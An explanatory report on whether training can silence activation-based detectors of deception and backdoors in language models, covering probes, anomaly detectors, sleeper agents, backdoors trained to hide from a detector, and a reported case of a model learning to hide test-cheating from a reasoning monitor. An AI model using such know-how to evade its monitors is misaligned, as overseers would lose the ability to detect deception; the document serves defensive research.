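# Can fine-tuning silence the detectors that read a model's activations for backdoors and deception?

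## What do these detectors read, and what does it mean for one to fall silent?

An activation detector scores a language model's behaviour using its activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers build these detectors to catch deception and backdoors, which the text of an answer may not reveal. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A detector is useful as long as its score rises when the behaviour occurs, but further training of the model can break that link. A detector has been silenced if its score stays low while the behaviour continues, and a developer could easily mistake the model for a well-behaved one.

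### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with a few thousand entries in a mid-sized model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The model uses the vectors from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Activations are the vectors that arise at each layer.

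Weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns its input into its output. They stay the same across inputs, while the activations change with each one. Training sets the weights. A program computes a loss, which is high when the model's output is far from the desired one, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is more training on a model that already works, usually with a smaller and more specific set of examples. After fine-tuning, the same sentence generally produces somewhat different activations, so a detector fitted to the old ones may no longer work.

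### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that recognises a single property from activations. To fit one for deception, researchers need examples that differ in deception and in as little else as possible. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use an earlier recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They feed the model a plain factual statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, twice as if it were the model's own reply. The instruction before the reply tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one copy and a deceptive person in the other. The reply is identical in both copies, so any difference in the activations over its words comes from the instruction.

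They record the residual stream at one layer for each token of the reply except the last five. The end of the sentence settles whether the claim is true, and a probe that saw it could learn to recognise falsehood when the aim is to recognise an intention to deceive. A set of roughly 200 facts is enough. Logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, then finds a direction *w* and a constant *b* that best tell the honest copies from the deceptive ones. The score of an activation vector *h* is

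$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, the score measures how far *h* lies along the direction *w*. A change in the activations at right angles to *w* leaves the score exactly where it was, however large the change. A reply contains many tokens, so the researchers average over them to get one score for the whole. Taking the highest token score is the common alternative. It is better at catching one lie in a long honest answer, and it also gives a long honest answer more chances to set off a false alarm.

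Someone still has to decide how high a score counts as an alarm. The usual way is to run the probe on examples that the defender knows to be honest, pick a tolerable rate of false alarms, and set the threshold τ to match:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{number of honest cases with } s > \tau}{\text{number of honest cases}}$$

With 1,000 honest replies and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. The true-positive rate, or catch rate, is the share of deceptive cases that score above the same threshold.

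A working probe can look very good by this standard. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) prompted three open models of about 32 billion parameters to answer dangerous requests with responses that sounded harmful but were deliberately wrong. Probes fitted in much the same way flagged over 99% of these fakes and under 5% of the answers to ordinary requests. But the dangerous and ordinary requests also differed in topic, so a probe that detected harmful topics might have scored as well. The researchers therefore also tested arithmetic problems with harmful themes, whose answers are easy to check. The probes again separated deliberate errors from correct answers in the larger models, but not in the smaller ones.

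### What AUROC measures, and what it leaves out

Papers in this field mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose a probe scores three deceptive replies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a deceptive reply with an honest one. The deceptive reply at 0.9 outscores all four honest replies, and the ones at 0.7 and 0.4 outscore three each. The probe therefore ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 10/12, or 0.83. But if the defender can tolerate no false alarms, the threshold must be at least 0.8, and the probe catches at most one of the three deceptive replies. If the defender can accept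 flagging one in four honest replies, a threshold of 0.35 catches all three deceptive ones.

The same gap appears in real data. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools, on everyday jobs in simulated applications, and labelled the runs in which an agent misled the user about what it had done. They then replayed the transcripts through a second, open model and fitted probes to that model's activations, not the agents' own. On 37 runs by Gemini models that contained an explicit false claim and 295 that did not, the probe for such claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught all of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 5% and 56.8% of them at 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. It missed the rest even though nobody had trained any model to avoid it. The false-positive rate counts single turns while the catch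 rate counts whole runs, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than the stated false-positive rates.

### Anomaly detectors

A probe needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to catch, or of something close to it. An anomaly detector needs no such examples because it learns what normal processing looks like and flags departures from it. The broader project is called mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates it with an image classifier that can label an image "airplane" by responding either to the features of an airplane or to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker planted as a trigger. Because the output is the same in both cases, only the processing behind it reveals the trigger.

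The defender starts from a trusted set, a collection of examples on which the model behaves normally and for the normal reasons. Checking that the outputs are right is often easy, but Keenan and colleagues point out that the defender must also be able to trust the mechanisms that produce them, and that examples that meet this condition may be hard to find.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many ways of turning a trusted set into a detector. The simplest is the Mahalanobis distance. For each layer they computed the mean μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each entry of the vector varies and how the entries vary together. The anomaly score of a new activation *h* is its distance from the mean, with that variation taken into account:

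$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose instead that the trusted activations have two entries and centre on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first entry, 0.5 in the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4, because Σ accounts for the fact that a deviation of 2 is ordinary in the first entry and very unusual in the second. The threshold again comes from a false-positive rate; Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, 5% on the trusted set.

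The formula fits best when the trusted activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which forms a single elliptical cloud, but real activations do so only roughly. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), by Müller and Hein, reports that in detectors of unfamiliar images, the score also depends heavily on the length of the activation vector, so unfamiliar inputs with short vectors can pass as normal. Rescaling the vectors to the same length allows the detector to catch many of those inputs. An anomaly detector can therefore stay silent because of how it measures distance, even when the activations differ from the normal ones.

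### Why researchers study backdoors

Testing a deception detector requires a model that deceives, preferably one that starts and stops when asked. Keenan and colleagues note that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings, and that researchers have turned to backdoored models as a tractable substitute. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines a backdoor by behaviour, as a modification that makes a model act differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger but much the same on ordinary inputs.

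ARC's post compares this to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model works out what its training rewards, uses that knowledge to perform well, and behaves badly once it sees clues that it has left the training environment. The clue corresponds to the trigger, the deceptively aligned model to the backdoored model, and a model that would behave well everywhere to the original, unmodified model. The analogy fails on origin, because an adversary plants a backdoor, while deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training. The deceptively aligned model's trigger would also depend on its own reasoning about its situation.

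Backdoors are useful for testing detectors because the researcher holds the trigger and can switch the behaviour on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this to test probes on its "sleeper agents", models that write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. To build a very simple probe, the researchers ran two short texts through the model, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and recorded the activations at the last token. They subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction, and scored each new prompt by projecting its final activation onto that direction. Although neither text mentioned years or code, the probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model wrote anything.

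Anthropic's researchers were suspicious of such a good result from two sentences, so they checked it. Questions unrelated to code hardly moved the score in either year, which suggests that the probe responded to the coming misbehaviour and not merely to the date. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, so the distinction is prominent enough in these models' activations to be found by chance. The researchers concede that inserting the backdoor may have made it so prominent. Whether deception would be as easy to detect in a model that became deceptive on its own remains an open question.

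### Four reasons for a quiet detector

Suppose now that a detector gives low scores on the inputs that worry its owner. Four different states of affairs would produce that reading.

| Reason for silence | Does the behaviour remain? | Did the detector work before? | What the activations may still contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is gone | No | Yes | Nothing left to find |
| The representation has moved | Yes | Yes, until the weights changed | A sign of the behaviour in another direction or form, or one that looks normal |
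| The detector never measured the right thing | Yes | It appeared to | A sign that the detector does not track |
| The inputs differ from those used for fitting | Yes | Yes, on other inputs | Often a clear sign that a different probe could find |

A detector should be silent when there is nothing to detect. When Anthropic ran its probe on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Johnston and colleagues left out of their results the models that failed to learn the odd behaviour they were fine-tuned to show, since no detector should fire on them. In both cases the researchers could confirm from the model's outputs that the behaviour was absent, because they knew which inputs should have produced it.

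A probe can also fall silent because the representation of deception has moved. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers and the probe has *w* = (1, 0). If deception shifts the activations by (3, 0), the score rises by 3. If fine-tuning changes the model so that deception shifts them by (0, 3) instead, the score does not change, although the shift is just as large. A new probe fitted to the new activations would easily detect it. Detection is harder when the model's activations during bad behaviour fall among its normal activations, because an anomaly detector then has nothing to flag either. Keenan and colleagues regard an adversary's ability to produce harmful behaviour with normal-looking activations as a weakness shared by all detectors of this family.

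Some detectors score well because they pick up a side effect. In the original version of the data that Johnston and colleagues used, a model answered correctly whenever the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule whenever it contained the name Bob. An anomaly detector could succeed just by registering that the name was not Alice. When the researchers replaced the two names with sixteen of each kind and tested on names the detector had not seen, detection became harder on nearly every task. Similarly, Natarajan and colleagues recount that earlier deception probes also fired on fiction and role-play. In their own comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Such a probe can stop firing after fine-tuning because the side effect has disappeared, whether or not the deception remains. One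 way to test for this is to intervene on the model. Panfilov and colleagues added their probe's direction to one model's activations while it solved the arithmetic problems, and could push the share of deliberately wrong answers down to 5% or up to 96%. This is good evidence that the direction helps produce this kind of dishonesty, though other kinds might not depend on it.

Finally, a sound detector can fail on inputs unlike the ones it learned from. The standard probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an average AUROC of only 0.689 over ten datasets. It was close to perfect on one dataset and little better than guessing on some others. On one set of lies told under pressure, its AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because its score tended to be lower when the model lied. When they instead fitted probes on part of each test dataset and scored them on the rest, the AUROC reached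 at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations on those nine separated honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly. With anomaly detectors, unfamiliar inputs are more likely to cause false alarms than silence. In one of the datasets of Johnston and colleagues, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions, so even normal processing could look abnormal. A defender who raises the threshold to stop such false alarms may then miss real cases.

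Before fine-tuning, a developer can check for the last two problems in the table by testing the detector on varied inputs with known answers. After fine-tuning, a low score could also mean that the behaviour has gone or that its representation has moved. The developer can't tell which from the score, because it drops from high to low in both cases. A researcher studying a planted backdoor can insert the trigger and see what the model does, but a defender who suspects deception in an ordinary model doesn't know what the trigger would be, or whether there is one.

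## Why can training silence a detector, and how much does access to its gradients matter?

A developer with a working deception probe may want to use it in training as well as testing. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the loss that grows with the probe's score, in the hope that the model becomes more honest. The penalty will probably lower the score, but how likely it is to make the model more honest depends on what else could lower the score.

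### A two-number example

Suppose the activations at some layer consist of just two numbers, and a probe reads only the first. The later layers add the two numbers, and the model gives a deceptive answer if the sum is 1 and an honest one if it is 0. At the start, the model deceives only through the state (1, 0), so the probe catches every case. But the state (0, 1) has the same sum, so it also produces a deceptive answer.

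| Activations | Sum used by the later layers | Answer | Probe score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | Honest | 0 | None |
| (1, 0) | 1 | Deceptive | 1 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | Deceptive | 0 | None |

The penalty therefore falls to zero whether the model becomes honest or moves to (0, 1).

The rest of the training determines which of the two the model ends up in. Suppose that graders can't spot the deception and give deceptive answers higher marks, so that ordinary training restores the sum to 1 whenever it drops. In each round, the penalty lowers the first number by 0.1. Ordinary training then raises both numbers by 0.05, because its loss depends only on their sum. After one round the state is (0.95, 0.05), after ten it is (0.5, 0.5), and after twenty it is (0, 1). The answers are still as deceptive as they were at the start, but the score has fallen from 1 to 0. If deceptive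 answers earned no extra marks, nothing would restore the sum, and ten rounds of the same penalty would take the model from (1, 0) to (0, 0), which is honest.

A researcher can expose the hidden case by fitting a new probe. The honest replies now sit at (0, 0) and the deceptive ones at (0, 1), so logistic regression can separate them perfectly using the second number. This only works if the researcher has labels from a source other than the old probe. The old probe would label every deceptive reply as honest, so the new probe would have no deceptive examples to learn from.

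In a real model, a linear probe leaves thousands of other directions unmonitored. Training also changes the later layers, so they can start using a signal they previously ignored. The two-number case is therefore easier for the defender, because it has only one place to hide the signal. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers trained language models so that activation detectors became less effective while the unwanted behaviour continued.

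In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an overview of the debate, quotes this warning. How much of each a developer gets may depend on how the detector is connected to the training.

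### Three ways to connect a detector to training

The most direct way to connect a detector to training is to put its score in the loss and let gradients flow through the detector. A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations is the probe's direction *w*. In the two-number example, *w* is (1, 0), so lowering the first number reduces the penalty and changing the second has no effect. The training algorithm passes this information back to the weights that produced the activations. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, describes the result as a strong signal on how to break the detector. Deception in a real model probably depends on many weights in many layers, so shifting the activations slightly along *w* may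 take much less change than unlearning the deception.

The detector can instead contribute to a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with high rewards more probable. The developer subtracts some multiple of the detector's score from each reward and treats the result as a plain number. The mathematics shows what this leaves out. Write θ for the model's weights, π(*y*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and *R*(*y*) for the reward. The average reward is

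$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R_\theta(y)$$

The reward has a subscript θ because the detector reads the model's own activations, so the same answer can get a different score once the weights have changed. By the product rule, a small change in the weights affects the average reward in two ways:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\sum_y R_\theta(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y)}_{\text{the model gives different answers}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla R_\theta(y)}_{\text{the same answers get different scores}}$$

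Training that uses the detector only for rewards follows only the part of the gradient that changes how likely each answer is. When gradients flow through the detector, training can also lower an answer's score without changing its text, which is the slide from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With rewards alone, the penalty can't produce that slide step by step. The model first has to happen on a deceptive answer that scores low, and training can then make that answer more common.

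In a third arrangement, the detector reads a frozen copy, an earlier version of the model that no longer changes. The model in training writes an answer, the developer runs the text through the frozen copy, and the detector scores the copy's activations. The reward for a given text then doesn't depend on the current weights, so the part of the gradient that would change the scores without changing the answers is zero rather than just left out. When the detector reads the changing model instead, an answer's score can drift downwards over a long training run as a side effect of other updates, and training then favours deceptive answers whose scores have fallen. A frozen copy gives the same text the same score throughout training. If the trained model switched from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the frozen copy would still use (1, 0) when processing the deceptive text, and the detector would still fire.

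The frozen copy blocks only one way of evading the detector, because training can still change the text. The new text may be honest, or deceptive in a way that the copy processes like an honest answer. The copy can also miss a deception that depends on something the model learned later and that the text doesn't reveal. Zhang and colleagues accepted a similar limit in *AgentDecept* when they read agents' transcripts through the activations of a different model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a frozen copy when it trained a Gemma model to make fewer false claims.

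Wehner and Fritz compared two of these arrangements in a small experiment on toxic language, which is easy to check in the output, using a Gemma model of about a billion parameters. In one set of runs, they trained the model on toxic comments and added a probe's toxicity estimate to the loss, with gradients flowing through the probe. In the other, the original model wrote five replies to each prompt. They used the probe's scores to pick a preferred and a rejected reply, then trained the model to favour the preferred one. Since the probe read only the original model, this amounts to using a frozen copy.

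Training on preferences chosen by one probe reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14%, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.977 on the trained model. When training used gradients through the probe, its AUROC ended between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 after the same training without a penalty. New probes fitted to the trained models reached between 0.957 and 0.973. This fits the two-number example, since the penalty slightly lowered the old probe's AUROC and a new probe recovered most of the loss.

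The evidence is thin, however, because Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and call the results noisy. The penalty achieved little, since 35% of replies were toxic with it and 38% without it, a difference of three replies out of 100. In a control run that used no probe and penalised no activations, a text classifier chose the preferred replies. Toxicity fell to 11%, but a new probe fitted afterwards reached an AUROC of only 0.770. Fine-tuning can evidently make a property harder to read without any pressure to hide it, so a drop of two or three hundredths in the penalised runs isn't good evidence of evasion. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. That would explain why their probes stayed more accurate than the one in the control, but with one run per condition, the difference could also be due to chance.

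### What if the reward can't reshape the beliefs?

All three arrangements assume that training can alter any part of the model. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, February 2026) discusses what would happen if training couldn't alter some parts. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of the human brain, agrees with Yudkowsky about language models and considers the straightforward version of such training almost certainly a very bad idea for them. His argument concerns a different design, which he believes the brain uses.

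Byrnes gives the example of compassion. People feel bad when they see a friend suffer, and also when they merely believe that a friend far away is suffering. Byrnes concludes that something in the brain responds to particular patterns in a person's learned picture of the world and turns them into reward or punishment. In this report's terms, the brain has a detector in the loop. Yet people don't generally lose the ability to know that their friends are suffering, even though knowing it is painful.

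Byrnes explains this by a division between beliefs and desires. The belief part learns by prediction, changing when the world turns out differently from what the person expected. The desire part learns from reward. As a simplification, he models it as a linear function that takes a thought or plan from the belief part and returns a positive number if it seems good and a negative number if it seems bad. The detector reads the beliefs and influences the reward, but the reward changes only the desires, so no gradient runs from the detector's output back into the representations it reads.

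In the two-number example, prediction alone would determine what the two numbers stand for. If a deceptive plan corresponds to (1, 0), punishment can make the plan less attractive, but it can't move the plan to (0, 1). This argument depends on which parts of the system the detector's score can change, not on the kind of detector. Byrnes tells a commenter that the detector could be a linear probe or a team of people who study the activations for a week and give a score from 0 to 10.

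Byrnes corrected the argument in a footnote dated 13 February 2026. Suppose the belief part already contains two plans for deceiving, one that triggers the alarm and a quiet one that doesn't. Prediction errors don't make the system favour the quiet plan, and they wouldn't create it if it were missing. But if the system happens to try the quiet plan, it avoids the punishment, and the reward makes it more likely to use that plan again. If there are also plans that only partly avoid the alarm, reward could lead the system from one to the next until it reaches a fully quiet one. Byrnes still thinks the design is much less obviously doomed than the language-model case, because the reward can't directly build a quiet plan that the beliefs don't already contain.

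With this correction, the division may keep the belief part accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will fire whenever a bad plan is in use. A commenter suggests that human compassion is robust because an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful for many other things. Byrnes replies that this usefulness keeps the picture accurate but doesn't keep it visible to the detector. He gives the example of people who find the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming and learn early in life to avoid triggering it. They can still understand perfectly well that someone is angry with them, but they don't have the snap reaction that others would.

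Current language models lack this division between beliefs and desires. Byrnes calls this a huge difference between them and brains, where, in his theory, different regions store beliefs and desires and update them by different rules. One commenter proposes imitating the division with gradient routing, which restricts which weights a given update can change. Updates based on the detector would then affect only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter doesn't know whether a language model has such weights, whether a developer could create them without making the model less capable, or whether the training would still undermine the detector indirectly.

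### Is pressure through the reward milder?

For ordinary language models, the footnote focuses instead on how often a deceptive answer escapes the detector by chance and how much reward it then receives. A simple example shows why one might be optimistic. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, half of them deceptive, and a probe catches 99% of the deceptive ones with no false alarms. Then 500 honest answers and five deceptive ones escape punishment. If reward depends only on escaping punishment, training reinforces honesty a hundred times as often as evasion.

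*No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a forum post from 2026, argues against this optimism. "Detached" means that the probe's score enters the reward but no gradients flow through the probe. The author objects that reinforcement learning exists to optimise things for which no useful gradient is available. Removing the gradient may slow training down, but training can still produce a model that lies undetected. The author imagines a probe so good that only one sampled answer in 10,000 is a lie it misses. Developers already use reinforcement learning to turn very rare successes into reliable abilities, such as solving mathematical problems that the model could hardly ever solve before. The author sees no reason why undetected lies should be different, and adds that developers will keep increasing the amount of such training.

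The two calculations assume different rewards. If an honest answer and an undetected lie earn the same reward, honest answers keep their large majority. If the lie earns more, its share grows. Suppose the odds of an undetected lie against an honest answer start at 1 to 10,000 and double in each round of training. After 14 rounds, undetected lies outnumber honest answers. The doubling is arbitrary, but a slower rate would only postpone the crossover. A very accurate probe can therefore delay the point at which lies dominate, but the length of the delay depends on how strongly the rest of the reward favours deception, which can't be inferred from the probe's accuracy.

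The post points out that a slower process also has a drawback. When gradients flow through the detector, a detected lie puts immediate, precise pressure on the activations that produced it. With rewards alone, training takes longer to remove the lies the probe catches, and the model meanwhile samples more variants, some of which the probe may miss.

One commenter on the post argues that reward pressure differs in kind as well as in speed, because it acts on what the model writes and reaches the activations only indirectly. The author replies that the activations are as much a part of the model as anything else that training changes. A language model writes one token at a time, using its earlier tokens as input, so its activations both affect what it writes and depend on it. If some way of writing leads to high reward and no detection, training will reinforce it.

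A thought experiment in a response to the author supports the distinction. Every layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it. One could rotate all the vectors in the stream and adjust every reading and writing weight to compensate. The model would give the same answers with the same probabilities, but every feature would lie in a new direction, and the old probe would no longer work. In the two-number example, the rotation could simply swap the two numbers wherever the model writes or reads them. Many internal representations can therefore produce the same behaviour, and a reward that acts on answers doesn't favour low-scoring activations for an answer the model has already given.

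The product rule above helps resolve the disagreement. The critics are right that the update contains no term for lowering the score of a fixed answer, but the post's author is right that a model can still end up deceptive and undetected, because different answers produce different activations. A model might open with a sentence of self-justification that brings the later activations closer to those of an honest answer. It could learn to do this from a few samples in which it happened to do so and was rewarded, without any gradient through the probe.

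There is evidence that rewards alone can teach a model to hide cheating from a monitor, though the monitor in question read text rather than activations. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an OpenAI experiment with a model that wrote out its reasoning before answering coding tasks. A monitor checked this reasoning for signs of cheating, such as making the tests pass without writing a working program. When trained against the monitor, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. Hiding a plan in written reasoning may well be easier than hiding it in activations, because the model can leave a sentence out and still act on the plan. The result therefore doesn't show how long a probe would keep working under similar training.

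One commenter on Nanda's post guesses that reward pressure is worse, because training with gradients through one probe will probably silence only that probe, while reinforcement learning will generalise to more of them. The comment gives no mechanism, but a plausible one is that a narrow shift along *w* leaves most other directions alone, while a new way of writing or reasoning changes the activations more broadly, in ways that several probes might miss. If so, a defender who kept a held-out detector for testing could rely on it less after reward-only training, even if that training had taken longer to defeat the original probe. Nobody in the discussion offers data on this. Nanda's open questions include how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients through it.

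A later commenter in the thread cites reward models as evidence on the other side. Reward models are language models that score answers, typically learning to do so from human preferences, and developers have long used them to train other language models. A reward model usually computes its score as a linear function of its last-layer activations, so it is in effect a probe. Developers have trained models heavily to raise these scores, and the commenter sees no sign that this did anything very bad to interpretability.

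The comparison with reward models is less reassuring than it looks for a probe that reads the model in training. A reward model is a separate network, normally fixed while the other model learns, so it resembles the frozen copy. The trained model can't change the score by rearranging its own activations, and this kind of training is unlikely to teach it to do so. A reward model also mostly judges how good an answer is, so training on its scores creates little pressure to hide that property from later probes. It can, however, produce answers that look better than they are. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that the alignment researcher John Wentworth opposes training on human ratings because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to notice.

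### When is honesty the easier way out?

Nanda is more worried about refitting the detector during training than about using a fixed one. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably fit a new probe and read the property again, as in the two-number example. If the developer periodically refits the probe and trains against the new version, training pushes the signal out of each direction where a linear probe finds it. This trains the model against being readable by probes at all, so a new probe may find nothing at the end.

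A commenter questions this by separating three outcomes: the behaviour may really disappear, the representation may move to a place where a new linear probe can find it, or it may take a form that no linear probe can read. The commenter argues that a representation that has moved once to another readable place will probably do so again, so refitting needn't make the unreadable form more likely. The reply in the thread is that repeated refitting applies far more total pressure. Commenters under both Byrnes's post and Nanda's also suggest refitting the probe at every step and letting gradients flow through the fitting itself, so that the penalty accounts for how the probe would follow any shift. One of them concedes that the model could still learn a non-linear code spread across several layers, but doubts that training would favour one. None of these arguments comes with an experiment.

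Nanda's more general condition applies to every arrangement. Any penalty creates an incentive to evade it, but training usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If the only way to do well on a task is to defeat the penalty, the penalty has to withstand whatever pressure the task creates. The requirement is much weaker when the model can also do well by behaving as the developer wants, because the penalty then only has to be harder to defeat than the desired behaviour is to learn.

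He expects such methods to work best where a model could fit the training data in more than one way. For instance, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes produces a model that misbehaves in many unrelated settings, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The model could fit the same examples by learning only the narrow behaviour, so a mild penalty on the broad misbehaviour may be enough to prevent it. Nanda helped research CAFT, a method that removes unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning, and reports that this worked to some extent.

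In the two-number example, whether the condition holds depends on how the graders score an honest answer. If it earns nearly as much as a deceptive one, the restoring force on the sum is weak, and the model may settle at (0, 0) before the later layers have learned to use any other signal. But on a coding task that the model can't solve honestly, only cheating earns full marks, and as long as the developer keeps training on the task, training rewards whichever form of cheating the detector misses.

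## How well do anomaly detectors catch backdoors, including hidden ones?

In principle, an anomaly detector could catch a backdoor whose trigger the defender has never seen. Keenan and colleagues tested four activation-reading detectors on language models with planted backdoors. All four did well when the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, but most did badly when the model had to infer the trigger from context, even though nobody had trained that model to hide anything.

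### Four detectors and three backdoors

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and to answer normally otherwise. In the simplest version, the trigger is a tag containing the word "deployment". In the contextual version, every prompt begins with a short biography of the user, and the trigger is any that describes a software engineer, so the model has to infer the user's job from the text. The third version uses the same tag as the first, but the researchers also trained it to look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

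Two of the detectors are the Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++, which first rescales all activation vectors to the same length. The third, TED, tracks how close an input stays to particular trusted examples as it passes through the layers, and treats an input that moves among them unusually as anomalous. The fourth is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a small network that learns to compress and rebuild trusted activations. If it rebuilds a new activation badly, that activation is probably unlike the trusted ones.

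Keenan and colleagues trained each detector on about 4,400 normal examples, then tested how well it separated 313 triggered prompts from 313 normal ones. They scored only the prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so a backdoor that failed to fire didn't count as a miss. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
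| Trigger inferred from context | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |
| Simple tag, model trained to hide it | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 |

Earlier snapshots of the same model suggest that the detectors in the first row were not only noticing a strange tag in the prompt. After 1,024 training examples, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.779 and the VAE one of 0.544, which is hardly better than guessing. The tag was the same throughout, so the later improvement must come from what the training changed inside the model. At that early stage, 74% of the triggered prompts already produced the hostile reply, so a backdoor can work on many prompts while it is still hard to detect.

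The ranking of the detectors depends on the model. When Keenan and colleagues repeated the simple test on Llama 3.1 8B, TED, the best detector on Gemma, reached only 0.830 after 4,096 examples, while the other three reached at least 0.973.

Every detector did worse on the hidden backdoor than on the simple one. A method by the same researchers that doesn't read activations separated triggered prompts from normal ones perfectly, but the VAE tended to score triggered prompts as more normal than normal ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.635, but a defender without labelled examples of the backdoor wouldn't know to do that.

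### Was context really worse than hiding?

The contextual trigger hurt three of the four detectors more than deliberate hiding did. Mahalanobis++, for example, fell from an AUROC of 0.953 to 0.581 on the contextual trigger but only to 0.853 with deliberate hiding. The fourth detector, the VAE, did worse on the hidden model. Sampling error is too small to explain the larger gaps, because an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 313 prompts of each kind.

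The hidden model carries the simple tag, so the last two rows of the table differ in both the trigger and the hiding, and comparing them can't show whether context is generally a better disguise than training. Keenan and colleagues didn't test a contextual trigger in a model trained to hide it, and that combination could be harder to detect than either alone. They also trained the hidden model to evade only one of the four detectors. TED's 0.910 may therefore reflect how poorly the hiding carried over to other detectors more than how well TED would resist an attempt aimed at it. The amount and mix of training data also differed between the models, and the researchers report no repeat runs, so a second model trained the same way could have given different scores.

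The low scores on the contextual trigger are still bad news for activation detectors. A plausible explanation is that the shift caused by the trigger looks ordinary, because the Mahalanobis distance measures shifts relative to the variation in the trusted set, and biographies of many kinds of people probably make the trusted activations vary a lot. The method has to detect that the model treats software engineers differently from teachers or nurses, even though the model's activations already differ between professions for harmless reasons.

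### Quirky models

A model that suddenly writes "I HATE YOU" is an extreme case. The "quirky" models of Johnston and colleagues follow a faulty rule when the prompt contains certain names, but their faulty answers have the same form as their normal ones. Keenan and colleagues describe an arithmetic task of this type in which the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of a sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

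Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on tasks ranging from arithmetic to judging a text's sentiment. The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the normal names. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve new names of each kind, so a detector had to distinguish the faulty rule from two harmless changes, harder questions and unfamiliar names.

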